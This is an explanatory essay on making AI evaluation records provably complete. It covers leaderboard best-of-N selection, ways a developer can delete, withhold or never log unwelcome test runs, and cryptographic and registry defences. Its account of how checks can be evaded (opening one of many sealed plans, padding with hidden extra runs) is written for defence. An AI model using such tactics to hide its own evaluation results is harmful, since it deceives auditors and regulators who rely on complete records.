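# Proving that an AI evaluation record is complete with cryptographic commitments and append-only logs

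## What it means for an evaluation record to be complete

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release. Some tests measure skill, such as how many programming problems a model can solve, and others check for danger, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. The company usually runs most of these tests itself, on its own machines, and then publishes a summary or gives it to an auditor or a regulator. The summary is based on the evaluation record, which is the set of files showing which test ran on which model, when, with what settings and with what result.

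An evaluation record is complete when it includes everything that happened within an agreed scope. Outsiders find this hard to check because a missing test may leave no visible gap in the remaining files. A company can run one test ten times and report only the best result without ever writing down a false number. Cryptographers have good tools for proving that nobody has altered a document since a given date, but these protect only what somebody recorded. Showing that nobody left anything out also requires a record that the company does not write, and this requirement causes most of the difficulty.

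### A leaderboard with 27 hidden entries

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into a score for each AI model. By 2025 the press and the industry were following the resulting ranking closely.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected some 5,800 live contests from January to March 2025 to identify unreleased models competing under cover names. In March alone they counted 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 over the three months. Including the site's separate leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43.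 The researchers disclose that some of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 private variants then made one model public, in second place. That model differed somewhat from the one the public could download. The site's operator wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

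Outsiders could count the 27 variants only because the contests took place on a website that Meta did not run, and they still could not see the private variants' scores. When a developer tests a model on its own machines, outsiders can see neither the number of variants nor their scores.

### What reporting the best run is worth

On a 200-question test, the score of a model with a true pass rate of 50% varies between attempts with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so roughly two attempts in three land between 46.5% and 53.5%. Suppose 27 variants, all with this same true pass rate, take the test once each. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant will score around 57% by luck alone.

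Much of the gain comes from the first few attempts. Reporting the better of two attempts adds about 2 points, the best of five about 4, and the best of ten between 5 and 6. The effect is smaller on a longer test. With 2,000 questions, the best of 27 attempts is only about 2 points too high. The 3.5-point figure is also roughly an upper limit on how much scores vary. If every attempt uses the same 200 questions, and the model always passes some of them and always fails others, scores will vary less than this, and picking the best one will add less.

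Singh and colleagues state that whenever scores contain any random error and a developer submits at least two variants, the expected value of the highest observed score is strictly greater than that of a single submission's score. They tested this in March 2025 by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

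The size of the effect on the real leaderboard is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this width determined the result. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap.

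LMArena's objection about the size is fair. Its objection about the overlap is weaker, because a developer who keeps the higher of two scores is exploiting random error. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on LMArena's side, usefully distinguishes between variants that score higher because they are better and variants that were lucky with their voters. Helping a developer find the better model is part of a benchmark's purpose, and Singh and colleagues agree that choosing among several final candidates is normal practice. Only the luck misleads readers, and it averages out as the site collects more votes.

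In March 2024 LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the site, wrote that the public leaderboard would list only models that third parties can use, so the scores of unreleased variants stayed off it. Singh and colleagues later asked for a ban on retracting scores and a published cap on private variants, perhaps three at a time. The rules have since moved partway toward these requests. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 18 September 2025 the site began labeling the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Under the October 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, nobody can halt the test of a public model once it has begun, and its score will appear. Little has changed for unreleased models, since developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw a variant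 before its score settles.

Fresh votes are a decent remedy for a website with a steady stream of visitors. A developer's internal safety test has no equivalent, because the developer decides when testing stops. On a test for dangerous abilities, the developer is also tempted to seek a low score rather than a high one.

Suppose that a score above some threshold obliges the developer to add safeguards, and that the model crosses the threshold with probability 0.7 on any one run. The probability that all five of a set of five runs cross it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The other 83% of the time, at least one run stays below, and the developer can truthfully report that run. With ten runs, the chance of at least one staying below rises to 97%. A reader who had all five results would usually see that most runs crossed the threshold, since at least three of the five do so about 84% of the time.

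### Runs, scope and who checks whom

These examples depend on what counts as a test. A *run* here means one execution of a test on one model in one configuration. The configuration includes anything that could change the result, such as the instructions given to the model, the tools it may use and the number of tries per question. Changing the configuration makes a different run, which is how Meta's customised entry and its public model could share a name and earn different scores. Runs that crash or that someone stops also count. Otherwise a developer could see a score approaching the threshold, stop the run at question 150 and claim it never happened.

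The *scope* defines which runs belong in the record by specifying the models, tests, configurations and dates. A record can be complete but useless if its scope is too narrow. For example, if the scope covers only the version that a company released, the record can omit every unreleased variant and still be complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an AI system unless it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to decide whether the claim is true, who writes each of those records, and the rule for deciding. "We tested the model thoroughly" specifies none of these. "The record contains every run of test T, version 2, on any model trained from checkpoint C, between 1 and 31 March" comes much closer to meeting these requirements, but it still needs to specify who wrote the record.

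The *developer* is the company that builds the model, performs the runs and keeps the record. The *verifier* is the outside party that must decide whether the record is complete. Organisations that could act as verifiers are new. One of them, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), launched in January 2026 and takes no cash from the leading AI companies. The law is also starting to require independent audits. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that an Illinois statute signed in July 2026 will make developers commission them from January 2028 if they build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

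### Three ways for a run to go missing

Imagine a developer that performs twelve runs in March and dislikes the ninth. It has three ways to keep that run from the verifier.

It can let the run enter the log and remove the entry afterwards. This is a *deleted run*. If a log that held twelve entries now holds eleven, for example, anyone who kept a copy of the earlier version, or even a short fingerprint of it, can detect the change.

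It can keep the log intact but hand over only part of it. The ninth run is then a *withheld run*. The private variants on Chatbot Arena were a similar case, since the operator had their results but they did not appear on the public leaderboard. A verifier who knows how many entries the log holds can ask for the missing one.

The developer can also perform the ninth run on a machine that never writes to the log. After such an *unlogged run*, the log contains eleven unaltered entries, numbered one to eleven, and the developer can show every one of them. No check on the log will reveal that there were twelve runs, because the eleven entries are intact and their numbering has no gap.

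Leaving a run out of the log takes no forgery and little planning. An engineer who does a quick trial before the "official" run may not think of it as a run. This makes it awkward to treat every unlogged run as fraud, and is another reason to write down the record's scope early.

### Integrity and completeness

A record has *integrity* when nobody has changed or removed anything in it since it was written. Deleting a run or editing a score breaks integrity. Failing to log a run leaves integrity intact but makes the record incomplete. People easily confuse the two properties, particularly when a vendor offers a "tamper-proof log" as if that guaranteed the log contains every run. Zhao distinguishes them and proves, under stated assumptions, that signatures and hash chains on a developer's own entries cannot establish completeness.

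Accountants have long used a related distinction. International Standard on Auditing 315 lists the assertions a company implicitly makes in its accounts, including *occurrence* and *completeness*. The accountancy body ACCA explains to its students that occurrence means the recorded transactions really happened, and completeness means the company recorded all the transactions it should have.

Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. To test occurrence, they pick recorded sales from the ledger and look for the invoice, dispatch note and customer's order behind each one. To test completeness, they start with customers' orders and trace them to the ledger, because a sample drawn from the ledger can't include a sale missing from it. Similarly, a verifier who picks ten entries from a developer's log of evaluation runs and asks for the transcripts can learn that those ten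 runs took place, but can't find an unlogged run this way, however many entries they pick.

Auditors also care about where the starting documents come from. In ACCA's example, an auditor checks for missing debts by comparing the company's own list of what it owes with statements from its suppliers. A supplier wants to be paid and has no reason to omit an invoice, so its statement is good evidence of debts that the company left off the list. Just as a company has a reason to omit debts, an AI developer has a reason to omit bad safety results. For AI evaluations, the counterpart of the supplier's statement is an *independent record*, a trace of runs written by someone or something that the developer does not control.

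Occurrence is also distinct from integrity. A developer could invent a run, log it the same day and never change the entry, which would have perfect integrity even though the run never happened. A developer could use invented runs to pad a record and make a bad result look like an exception.

### Hashes, commitments, signatures and timestamps

Cryptography contributes a small set of tools to all this, and the more elaborate designs for logs combine them.

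A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The hash of "abc" begins ba7816bf. The same input always gives the same output, changing one character gives an output that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same output. A verifier who recorded the hash of a results file in March can compute it again in June to check whether the file has changed. The recorded hash has to be kept where the developer cannot alter it, because a developer who changes the file could otherwise replace the old hash with a new one.

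A *commitment* fixes a document without revealing it. The developer publishes a value now and opens it later by showing the document, so that anyone can check that the two match. A hash of the document alone doesn't hide it if the contents are easy to guess. If the file says only how many of 200 questions the model passed, there are 201 possible files, and anyone can hash them all in well under a second to find the match. To prevent this, the developer hashes the document together with a *salt*, a long random number kept secret until the commitment is opened. For example, the developer publishes the hash of a secret 256-bit number followed by "passed 103 of 200", and reveals both the number and the sentence after the model's release. Readers can't work out the score from the published value before then, and the developer can't later claim that the score was 98. However, the developer could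 have published 27 such values and opened only one, because a commitment fixes the contents of a document but doesn't establish how many documents there are.

A *digital signature* ties a document to the holder of a secret key. The signer produces the signature with the secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. For example, if a developer signs the results file for run 9, it cannot later claim that the verifier made the file up, and the verifier cannot alter the file undetected, because the signature would no longer match. The signature is not evidence that the results are true, since a developer can also sign an invented score.

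A *trusted timestamp* shows that a document existed by a certain moment. The developer sends the document's hash, but not the document itself, to an outside timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. For example, a stamp dated 2 March on the hash of a test plan proves that somebody had written the plan by 2 March, provided that the service's clock is accurate and its signing key is secure. The stamp does not rule out that the plan is much older, or that the developer had already performed a few runs before writing it.

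## Committing to the test plan before the runs

A developer may have good reasons for choices that can also improve its score, such as leaving out twelve badly worded questions or restarting a run after a network failure. If it makes those choices after reading the scores, an outsider can't tell whether it made them for those reasons or to improve the result. A timestamped plan lets the developer prove that it made the choices by a certain date. It also gives the verifier an expected number of runs to compare with the log.

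### Haber and Stornetta's timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, 1991) first describes a simple service that keeps a copy of every document and records when it arrived. The service can read every document and needs a lot of storage, and customers have to trust it to record the correct time. Sending a hash instead of the document solves the privacy and storage problems, but the service could still sign a false date.

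They proposed linking the certificates, so that each new one includes data from the one before it. A service that wants to backdate a document to 2 March then has to insert a certificate between two March certificates that customers already hold, but the later of those contains data from the earlier one, not from the forgery. They also described a version with no central service, in which the document's hash selects several other users as if at random, and each of them signs the hash with the current time. Anyone who wants a false date then has to corrupt people they did not choose. Surety, the company that grew out of this work, later printed a weekly hash covering its recent certificates in the classified pages of the New York Times, so it could not alter those certificates without contradicting the copies of the newspaper held in libraries.

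### Writing, sealing and opening a plan

Suppose a developer intends to test a new model for a dangerous ability. Its plan could contain these lines:

| Line in the plan | Example | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | hash of the file holding the model's weights | testing a weaker variant under the same name |
| Test | version 2, with a hash of its 200 questions | dropping awkward questions later |
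| Configuration | exact instructions, tools, one try per question | quietly changing the set-up |
| Metric | share of questions passed, refusals counted as failures | choosing the kindest way to score |
| Threshold | add safeguards at 50% or more | moving the bar |
| Number of runs | five, numbered 1 to 5 | reporting the best of an unknown number |
| Stopping rule | every run covers all 200 questions | stopping when the score looks bad |
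| Retry rule | restart once after a machine failure, and keep both records | calling an unwelcome run a crash |

The line about refusals is easy to forget. If a model passes 90 questions, fails 90 and refuses 20, it scores 45% with refusals counted as failures and 50% with refusals left out, enough to decide whether it crosses this threshold. For this reason, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which offers a template for such plans, requires researchers to fix the treatment of refused and malformed answers in advance. For safety tests, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds the categories of harm, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria, all fixed before the deployment decision.

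The developer next puts the plan into *canonical form*, in which a given plan can be written in only one way, down to the last byte. Two files with the same content but different line endings, or with the same lines in a different order, have unrelated hashes, so an honest developer could fail its own check because a text editor added a blank line. PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an open format for such plans from an Estonian project called falsify. Its canonical form requires one character encoding, one style of line ending, alphabetically sorted field names and exactly one line break at the end. This is harder to get right than it sounds. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*, by PRML's author, reports that writing the software in Python, then in JavaScript, Go and Rust, exposed a different bug in the specification each time.

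Developers often want to keep a plan secret for a while, since it may reveal an unannounced model or the details of a weapons-related test. Hashing the plan alone may not hide it, because plans are fairly predictable. With 50 well-known tests, 10 metrics, 100 possible thresholds and between 1 and 20 runs, there are a million combinations, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in about a second. Including the hash of an unreleased model's weights would make the plan much harder to guess, but only until the developer shares that hash with an auditor or releases the weights. Hashing the plan together with a random 256-bit salt keeps the plan hidden for as long as the salt stays secret.

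The salt should have a fixed length. Otherwise the developer could later claim that an inconvenient first line of the plan was really the end of the salt, and the hash would still match. *Independent cryptographic review of PRML* calls for outside cryptographers to examine a set of questions on a budget of $1,500, including whether anyone can open one sealed PRML commitment as two different plans.

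Finally, the developer hashes the salt and plan together, has the hash timestamped, and starts the runs. To open the plan later, the developer gives the verifier both the plan and the salt. The verifier computes the hash again, compares it with the timestamped one, and checks the timestamp's signature. In falsify's demonstration, a plan with a threshold of 0.85 has a hash beginning 9cb2a71b. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 afterward changes the hash to one beginning 77559d46, and the software reports tampering even though the observed score of 0.934 would pass at either threshold.

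### Where to get the date

The quickest option is a timestamping authority that follows RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The authority usually answers within a second, and anyone can check its signature years later without contacting it. The weakness, which also bothered Haber and Stornetta, is that an authority that colludes with the developer can put any date on a certificate, as can anyone who steals its signing key. Developers can reduce this risk cheaply by using two unrelated authorities.

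A public log makes backdating harder because other people hold copies of it. One example is Rekor, which is run by Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, and uses the Merkle trees explained in a later section. PRML receipts can combine an RFC 3161 certificate, which supplies the time, with a numbered entry in Rekor. To fake an old receipt, someone would then have to corrupt the authority that issued the certificate and also deceive everyone who has been watching the log.

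No single operator can rewrite the date on a public blockchain such as Bitcoin, but its timestamps are imprecise because blocks arrive about every ten minutes on average, and sometimes much more slowly. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) recorded its plans in Bitcoin through a free service called OpenTimestamps. The block came before the first results for four steps of the work, but 5 to 22 minutes after them for three others. For those three, readers have only the study's own logs as evidence that the plan came first. Waiting for the block would have solved the problem, as would an RFC 3161 certificate.

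Many researchers don't have an outside party date their plans. The plan for the third study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives a freeze time of 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, but the only record of that time is in a private code repository, as the paper acknowledges. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan is genuine, but they must take the researchers' word for the date, because the version-control software Git lets users set any date for a change. *LuthorSQL* (2026), about a model that writes database queries, has the same limitation. According to its own records, one plan entered the repository together with the results it was meant to precede. Its authors intend to use an external registry in future.

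None of the three kinds of timestamp proves that the runs came after the plan. A developer can do the runs on Monday, write a plan on Tuesday that fits the results, get a valid timestamp for the plan on Wednesday and hand over the results on Friday.

A developer can close part of this gap by making the plan depend on something unpredictable. Suppose the test has 2,000 questions, and the plan states that each run will use 200 of them, chosen by a public random number due at noon on 3 March. Nobody can know before then which questions will be chosen. The developer could still try all 2,000 questions early and learn roughly how the model will do, but it can't pick a set of 200 on which the model happens to do well.

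### What a promised number of runs is worth

In the earlier example of twelve runs in March, the developer kept the ninth out of the log, and the eleven remaining entries had no gap in their numbering. With a timestamped plan for twelve runs, the verifier expects twelve entries, finds eleven, and can ask about the missing one even though nothing in the log shows that it is missing. A plan for "up to 50 runs" adds little, because almost any log would be consistent with it.

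The developer's obvious response is to perform a thirteenth run and put it in the empty place. A plan reveals missing runs but not extra ones. To see how much extra runs could distort the result, take the model from the previous section, which crosses the danger threshold on 70% of runs, and a plan for five runs. If the developer performs exactly five, the chance that most of them stay below the threshold is about 16%. If the developer secretly performs ten and reports the five lowest scores, only three of the ten need to stay below, and the chance rises to 62%. The chance that all five reported runs stay below rises from about 0.2% to 15%.

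Committing to a test plan makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it. A developer that wants to hide runs has to produce extra ones to fill the places the plan promised, and somebody else may be able to see the computing time they use. Without a plan, the developer could report five runs out of ten without ever claiming that there were only five. The plan forces it to make a specific false statement, such as presenting the sixth run as the third, and employees who know better can point to that statement.

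### Pilot runs and changes of plan

Developers need to try a test before they can write a good plan for it. The instructions may be unclear, or the scoring program may reject correct answers because of a stray comma. A rule against any runs before the plan is committed would lead honest developers to use bad tests or tell small lies about their trial runs.

Making the developer declare its pilot runs is more sensible. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* includes questions about how many versions of the instructions the researchers explored, which models they tried during development, and whether early results shaped the final hypotheses. Trying fifteen versions is not necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) applies the idea to individual runs, with a plan that labels three training runs as older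 than the freeze and ten as added afterwards. Readers can then give the three older runs less weight, or exclude them and check whether the conclusion still holds.

These declarations depend on honesty, because a developer that hides bad runs could also hide bad pilots. One way to avoid this problem is to write the plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes researchers who worked out their method on 14 released models, preregistered it on 25 March 2026, and committed to a rule for choosing among models that four companies had not yet released. Six models later qualified, and the researchers ran the confirmatory test on the first, Grok 4.20, which they couldn't have used in a pilot before preregistering.

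This is harder for a developer testing its own model, because it has access to early versions throughout training. It could still file the plan before training ends and identify the model by a rule, such as "the last checkpoint of training run R", instead of by its hash. That would prevent pilot runs on the final model, although the developer might learn nearly as much from the previous week's checkpoint.

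Plans also have to change sometimes. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how AI models handle conflicting information, handled this well. The researchers froze the plan for their third external test at 01:28 on 8 October. They then found a measurement flaw in earlier tests, and at 23:02 the same day they froze a separate amendment with its own hash, leaving the original in place. They say nobody had yet read an answer or a score from the third test, only statistics about the job's progress. A timestamp could establish when they wrote the amendment but not what they had looked at by then, so an amendment made during the runs always deserves more suspicion than one made before they start.

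It helps to decide beforehand how large a change invalidates the old runs. The plan in *What Does a Harness Repair?* requires a new set of results, under a new label, after any repair that changes the requests to the model, how its answers are read or scored, or the order of the calls. A similar rule for evaluation records would keep the runs from before the repair in the record and stop the developer from presenting a fresh attempt as a continuation of an old one.

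### Many plans, one opened

Someone can appear to predict three coin tosses by sealing all eight possible sequences in advance and opening only the correct one. A developer could do the same with test plans by filing eight for the same dangerous model, each with slightly different instructions or questions and each promising a single run. If the model crosses the threshold 70% of the time under every plan, the chance that at least one run stays below it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The developer can then open the plan for that run without disclosing the other seven, and every check described so far will still succeed.

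Sealing many plans and opening only one costs almost nothing. Services like OpenTimestamps combine the hashes of many customers into one and put only the combined value on the blockchain. A developer can do the same with its own plans, so that a single public entry covers a thousand of them and opening one reveals nothing about the other 999. Outsiders can't tell how many plans were sealed, so they can't demand to see the rest. A better hash or a more secure blockchain wouldn't help, because each commitment is sound on its own and the developer deceives by hiding how many it made.

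The remedy is a registry that counts each developer's plans. An outside body runs it and checks each developer's identity. When a developer submits a sealed plan, the registry assigns it the next number in that developer's sequence, signs the number, the hash and the time together, and publishes the number immediately. Anyone can then see how many plans the developer has filed, but not what is in them. The developer must open each plan by a set date and report what happened, even if it abandoned the work and performed no runs. It can give plans that are too sensitive to publish to the verifier in confidence.

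A verifier who receives plan 14 can now ask for the other 26. If one is still sealed after its opening date, it is reasonable to assume that the result was bad, because a developer that loses nothing by keeping plans sealed will keep the embarrassing ones sealed. Each developer should number its plans in a single sequence across all its models. Otherwise it could start again at 1 by renaming a model.

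A registry of this kind has weak points. A developer could file plans through a subsidiary or contractor. It could also hide the relevant plans among thousands of trivial ones, which is a reason to require each plan to state its scope in a form that software can sort. The registry could favour a client by giving two plans the same number and showing each to a different person, so outsiders need a way to compare what they have seen. The registry also has no record of runs that a developer performs without filing a plan. The verifier can refuse to count such runs as evidence of safety, but that does not reveal a dangerous result.

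### PRML and the official guidance

PRML is free software that handles most of the sealing procedure. Its nine fields are the format version, an identifier for the claim, the creation time, the metric, the direction of comparison (at least or at most), the threshold, the dataset with its hash, the random seed, and the name of whoever makes the claim. An add-on for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, can record more fields. The example in falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* also fixes the model version and a sample of 500.

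The nine fields don't include the number of runs. The seed helps a little, since in principle it makes a repeated run give the same result, but large models often give varying answers even with a fixed seed. PRML is therefore good evidence that a developer didn't move the threshold, but weak evidence of how many times the developer tried to meet it.

The falsify project says that a receipt does not show that the run happened after the timestamp, that the reported result is true, or that the threshold was sensible. The project has also published a worked example, which tests a method for watermarking AI-written text. It fixed six criteria on 11 October 2026, before the main run, and reported that 8 of 12 outcomes met them and 4 did not.

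Hardly anyone else uses the format yet. One person wrote the specification and all four existing versions of the software. In May 2026 the project publicly predicted that it would attract three outside contributors within 14 days, and got none. If nobody has adopted or paid for PRML by 1 February 2027, its author plans to stop active development. One assurance firm told the author that its contracts already fix the criteria before testing begins. That objection is reasonable when a client and a tester both sign the plan, because each holds a copy, but it is weaker when a developer tests its own model and nobody outside has seen the plan.

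According to the OECD, companies in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme, have live AI applications tested for up to three months, and a public case study or report follows. The falsify project read 29 case studies from the programme and found only 3 in which a reader could work out the rule that separated a good result from a bad one. The project sells a remedy for this problem, but it has published its classification of each document so that others can dispute it.

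*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public reporting on 635 AI benchmarks into one database, and the field for a preregistration link was filled for 0.0% of them. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the database was collected automatically from existing sources, and the researchers chose to leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems. The only other field at 0.0%, which records whether a benchmark is still maintained, is one that the automatic collection does not fill. Preregistered AI studies do exist, including several described above. Still, the figure shows that a reader who starts from a published benchmark score has practically no chance of finding a plan behind it.

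Official guidance has begun to ask evaluators to plan in advance. The US standards agency NIST released a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark tests of language models, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft asks evaluators to define their objectives, choose benchmarks to suit them, document the settings, track results over time and qualify their claims, according to a summary by Princeton researchers in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). It compares writing down criteria beforehand to preregistration in science. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends preregistration.

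In July, NAAIMES, an international network on AI measurement whose members are nine countries and the European Union, built on this draft. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells outside evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. If they adjust the instructions or the scoring between runs, they should document each iteration, including what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A developer that followed this advice would produce the pilot history that a verifier needs. The verifier would still want an outside party to confirm the history's date, and some way to know that no iteration is missing.

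### Two decades of clinical trial registries

Medicine has tried numbered public plans on a large scale. Drug companies and academics used to publish the trials that worked and leave the others unpublished, so leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would only publish trials registered before the first patient enrolled. A 2007 US law also required many trials to post their results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion.

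Registration seems to have changed what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials with US government funding. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things also changed, including the standard treatments that new ones had to beat.

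The duty to report results has worked less well. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. About 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all, which left some 1,500 without reported results. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any by the time of the study. Still, because every trial had a public number and a due date, the researchers could count the missing results and name the sponsors, which no one can do for AI safety tests.

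Researchers also depart from plans that anyone can read. In a project called COMPare, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered outcomes. In 58 of them, they found problems serious enough to write to the journal, mostly because the paper omitted registered outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The plans were public and dated, so the journals' reviewers could have made the same comparison, but apparently few did. An AI developer's sealed plan would need a verifier whose job includes comparing it with the results.

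Irving and Holden (2016), in *How blockchain-timestamped protocols could improve the trustworthiness of medical science*, hashed a trial protocol and recorded the hash through Bitcoin, so that anyone with the document could confirm that it existed by that date. This would help if someone suspected a registry of altering its own files. But ClinicalTrials.gov already keeps dated versions of each entry, and the COMPare team found switched outcomes without any cryptography. Replacing registration with private hashes on a blockchain would make things worse, because a sponsor could timestamp ten protocols and show the journal only one.

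## Recording every run in a hash-chained log

With a timestamped plan for five runs, the verifier knows how many results to expect, but the developer still has to record the runs as they happen. A developer who writes them up at the end of the month can easily omit a crash or a half-finished trial, by accident or on purpose. It is safer for the testing software to log the start and end of each run as separate entries, and to link the entries with hashes so that later changes can be detected.

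### What goes into an entry

The *harness* is the program that puts the questions to the model and scores its answers. It is the obvious choice to write the log because it already has all the settings and nobody has to remember to make an entry.

| Field | Entry | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Run number | start and outcome | to spot gaps and match each outcome to its start |
| Plan hash | start | to know which timestamped plan the run belongs to |
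| Model hash | start | to tell apart variants with the same name |
| Test and harness version | start | because a new scoring program can change the score |
| Random seed | start | to see whether the developer tried several seeds |
| Start time | start | to compare with the date of the plan |
| Outcome | outcome | success, failure, crash or abort |
| Score and transcript hash | outcome | to fix the result and the answers behind it |

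A run ends in *success* if the harness got through all the questions and produced a usable score, even a disappointing one. It ends in *failure* if the harness finished but the score is unusable, perhaps because the scoring program misread the answers. In a *crash*, the software or the machine stopped by itself, and in an *abort*, a person stopped it. Some cases will be borderline, so the plan should define the four outcomes.

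The transcript, which is the full text of the questions and answers, may be too large or dangerous to publish. Logging its hash lets the developer keep it private without being able to change it. The hash should go into the log as soon as the run ends, because people alter evaluation files for ordinary reasons. UK AISI's *inspect log*, the reference page for the log commands in Inspect, lists one command that excludes samples of a finished log from its metrics and another that scores them as empty attempts. An evaluator might well need these commands after finding that a tool had broken on twelve questions. If the original file's hash is already in the log, the developer can put the correction in a new entry, and the verifier can compare the two versions.

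### Writing the start entry first

If the harness logs only finished runs, an engineer who dislikes how run 3 is going can stop it and leave no entry. When the harness instead writes a start entry before sending the first question, run 3 is already in the log when she stops it, and she has to explain how it ended.

Existing tools don't always log the start and end of an evaluation separately. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a free software library that logs how an organisation trains, tests and approves a model. The library's add-on for training software writes separate entries for the start and end of fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), but only one entry for an evaluation, along with the latest metrics. An evaluation stopped halfway would presumably leave no entry.

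The rule that evaluation logs need already exists in a proposal for a different kind of log. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, describes how an AI service could record the requests it refuses. When a request arrives, the service writes an ATTEMPT entry before any safety check begins. It later writes exactly one outcome: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced the content, or ERROR if something broke. Once no requests are pending, the numbers must balance:

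ATTEMPT = DENY + GENERATE + ERROR

The equivalent rule for evaluation runs is:

starts = successes + failures + crashes + aborts

The draft requires each outcome to name one attempt, and doesn't allow two outcomes to name the same one, because comparing totals can miss a run with no outcome. Suppose a developer's log for March has twelve start entries and twelve outcomes (nine successes, one failure, one crash and one abort). The totals would match even if run 4 had two outcomes, an unwelcome score and a better one, and run 9 had none.

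An attempt without an outcome may mean that the logging is incomplete or that the request is still in progress. An evaluation run can last for days, so the plan should set a maximum length, after which the verifier counts an open run as aborted.

Kamimura acknowledges that the rule can't detect the removal of an attempt together with its outcome, because the totals still balance, or a request that never had an ATTEMPT entry. Detecting the first requires a commitment to the whole set of entries. Kamimura suggests that trusted hardware might help with the second, but wouldn't by itself prove that the service logged everything. Kamimura claimed in an earlier version of the draft that writing the attempt first "prevents" selective logging, but withdrew the word in the October 2026 version. The draft is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted, and it reports no known implementations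 outside Kamimura's organisation.

### A five-run chain worked by hand

A hash chain provides a commitment to the whole set of entries. The hash stored with entry number *i* is

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || entry_i)

where H is the hash function, || means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed public starting value. *QCIVET* (2026) uses this formula to protect the settings of quantum-computing experiments, and the library by Ojewale and colleagues works similarly, with the word GENESIS in place of the first previous hash. Because each hash depends on the one before, the fifth hash depends on all five entries.

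SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses a two-digit toy hash. Starting from 11, we compute each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the run number and the number of questions passed, and keeping the last two digits. Each run has a single entry to keep the arithmetic short.

| Run | Passed, out of 200 | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 7 × 11 + 1 + 104 = 182 | 82 |
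| 2 | 97 | 7 × 82 + 2 + 97 = 673 | 73 |
| 3 | 118 | 7 × 73 + 3 + 118 = 632 | 32 |
| 4 | 109 | 7 × 32 + 4 + 109 = 337 | 37 |
| 5 | 121 | 7 × 37 + 5 + 121 = 385 | 85 |

The developer would like this model to stay below 100 passes, so it dislikes runs 3 and 5 in particular.

If it *edits run 3* from 118 to 98, the verifier calculates 7 × 73 + 3 + 98 = 612 and finds that the hash should be 12, not 32.

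If it *deletes run 3*, the run numbers jump from 2 to 4. The link also fails because run 4 now follows a hash of 73. The calculation is 7 × 73 + 4 + 109 = 624, which gives a hash of 24, but the log has 37.

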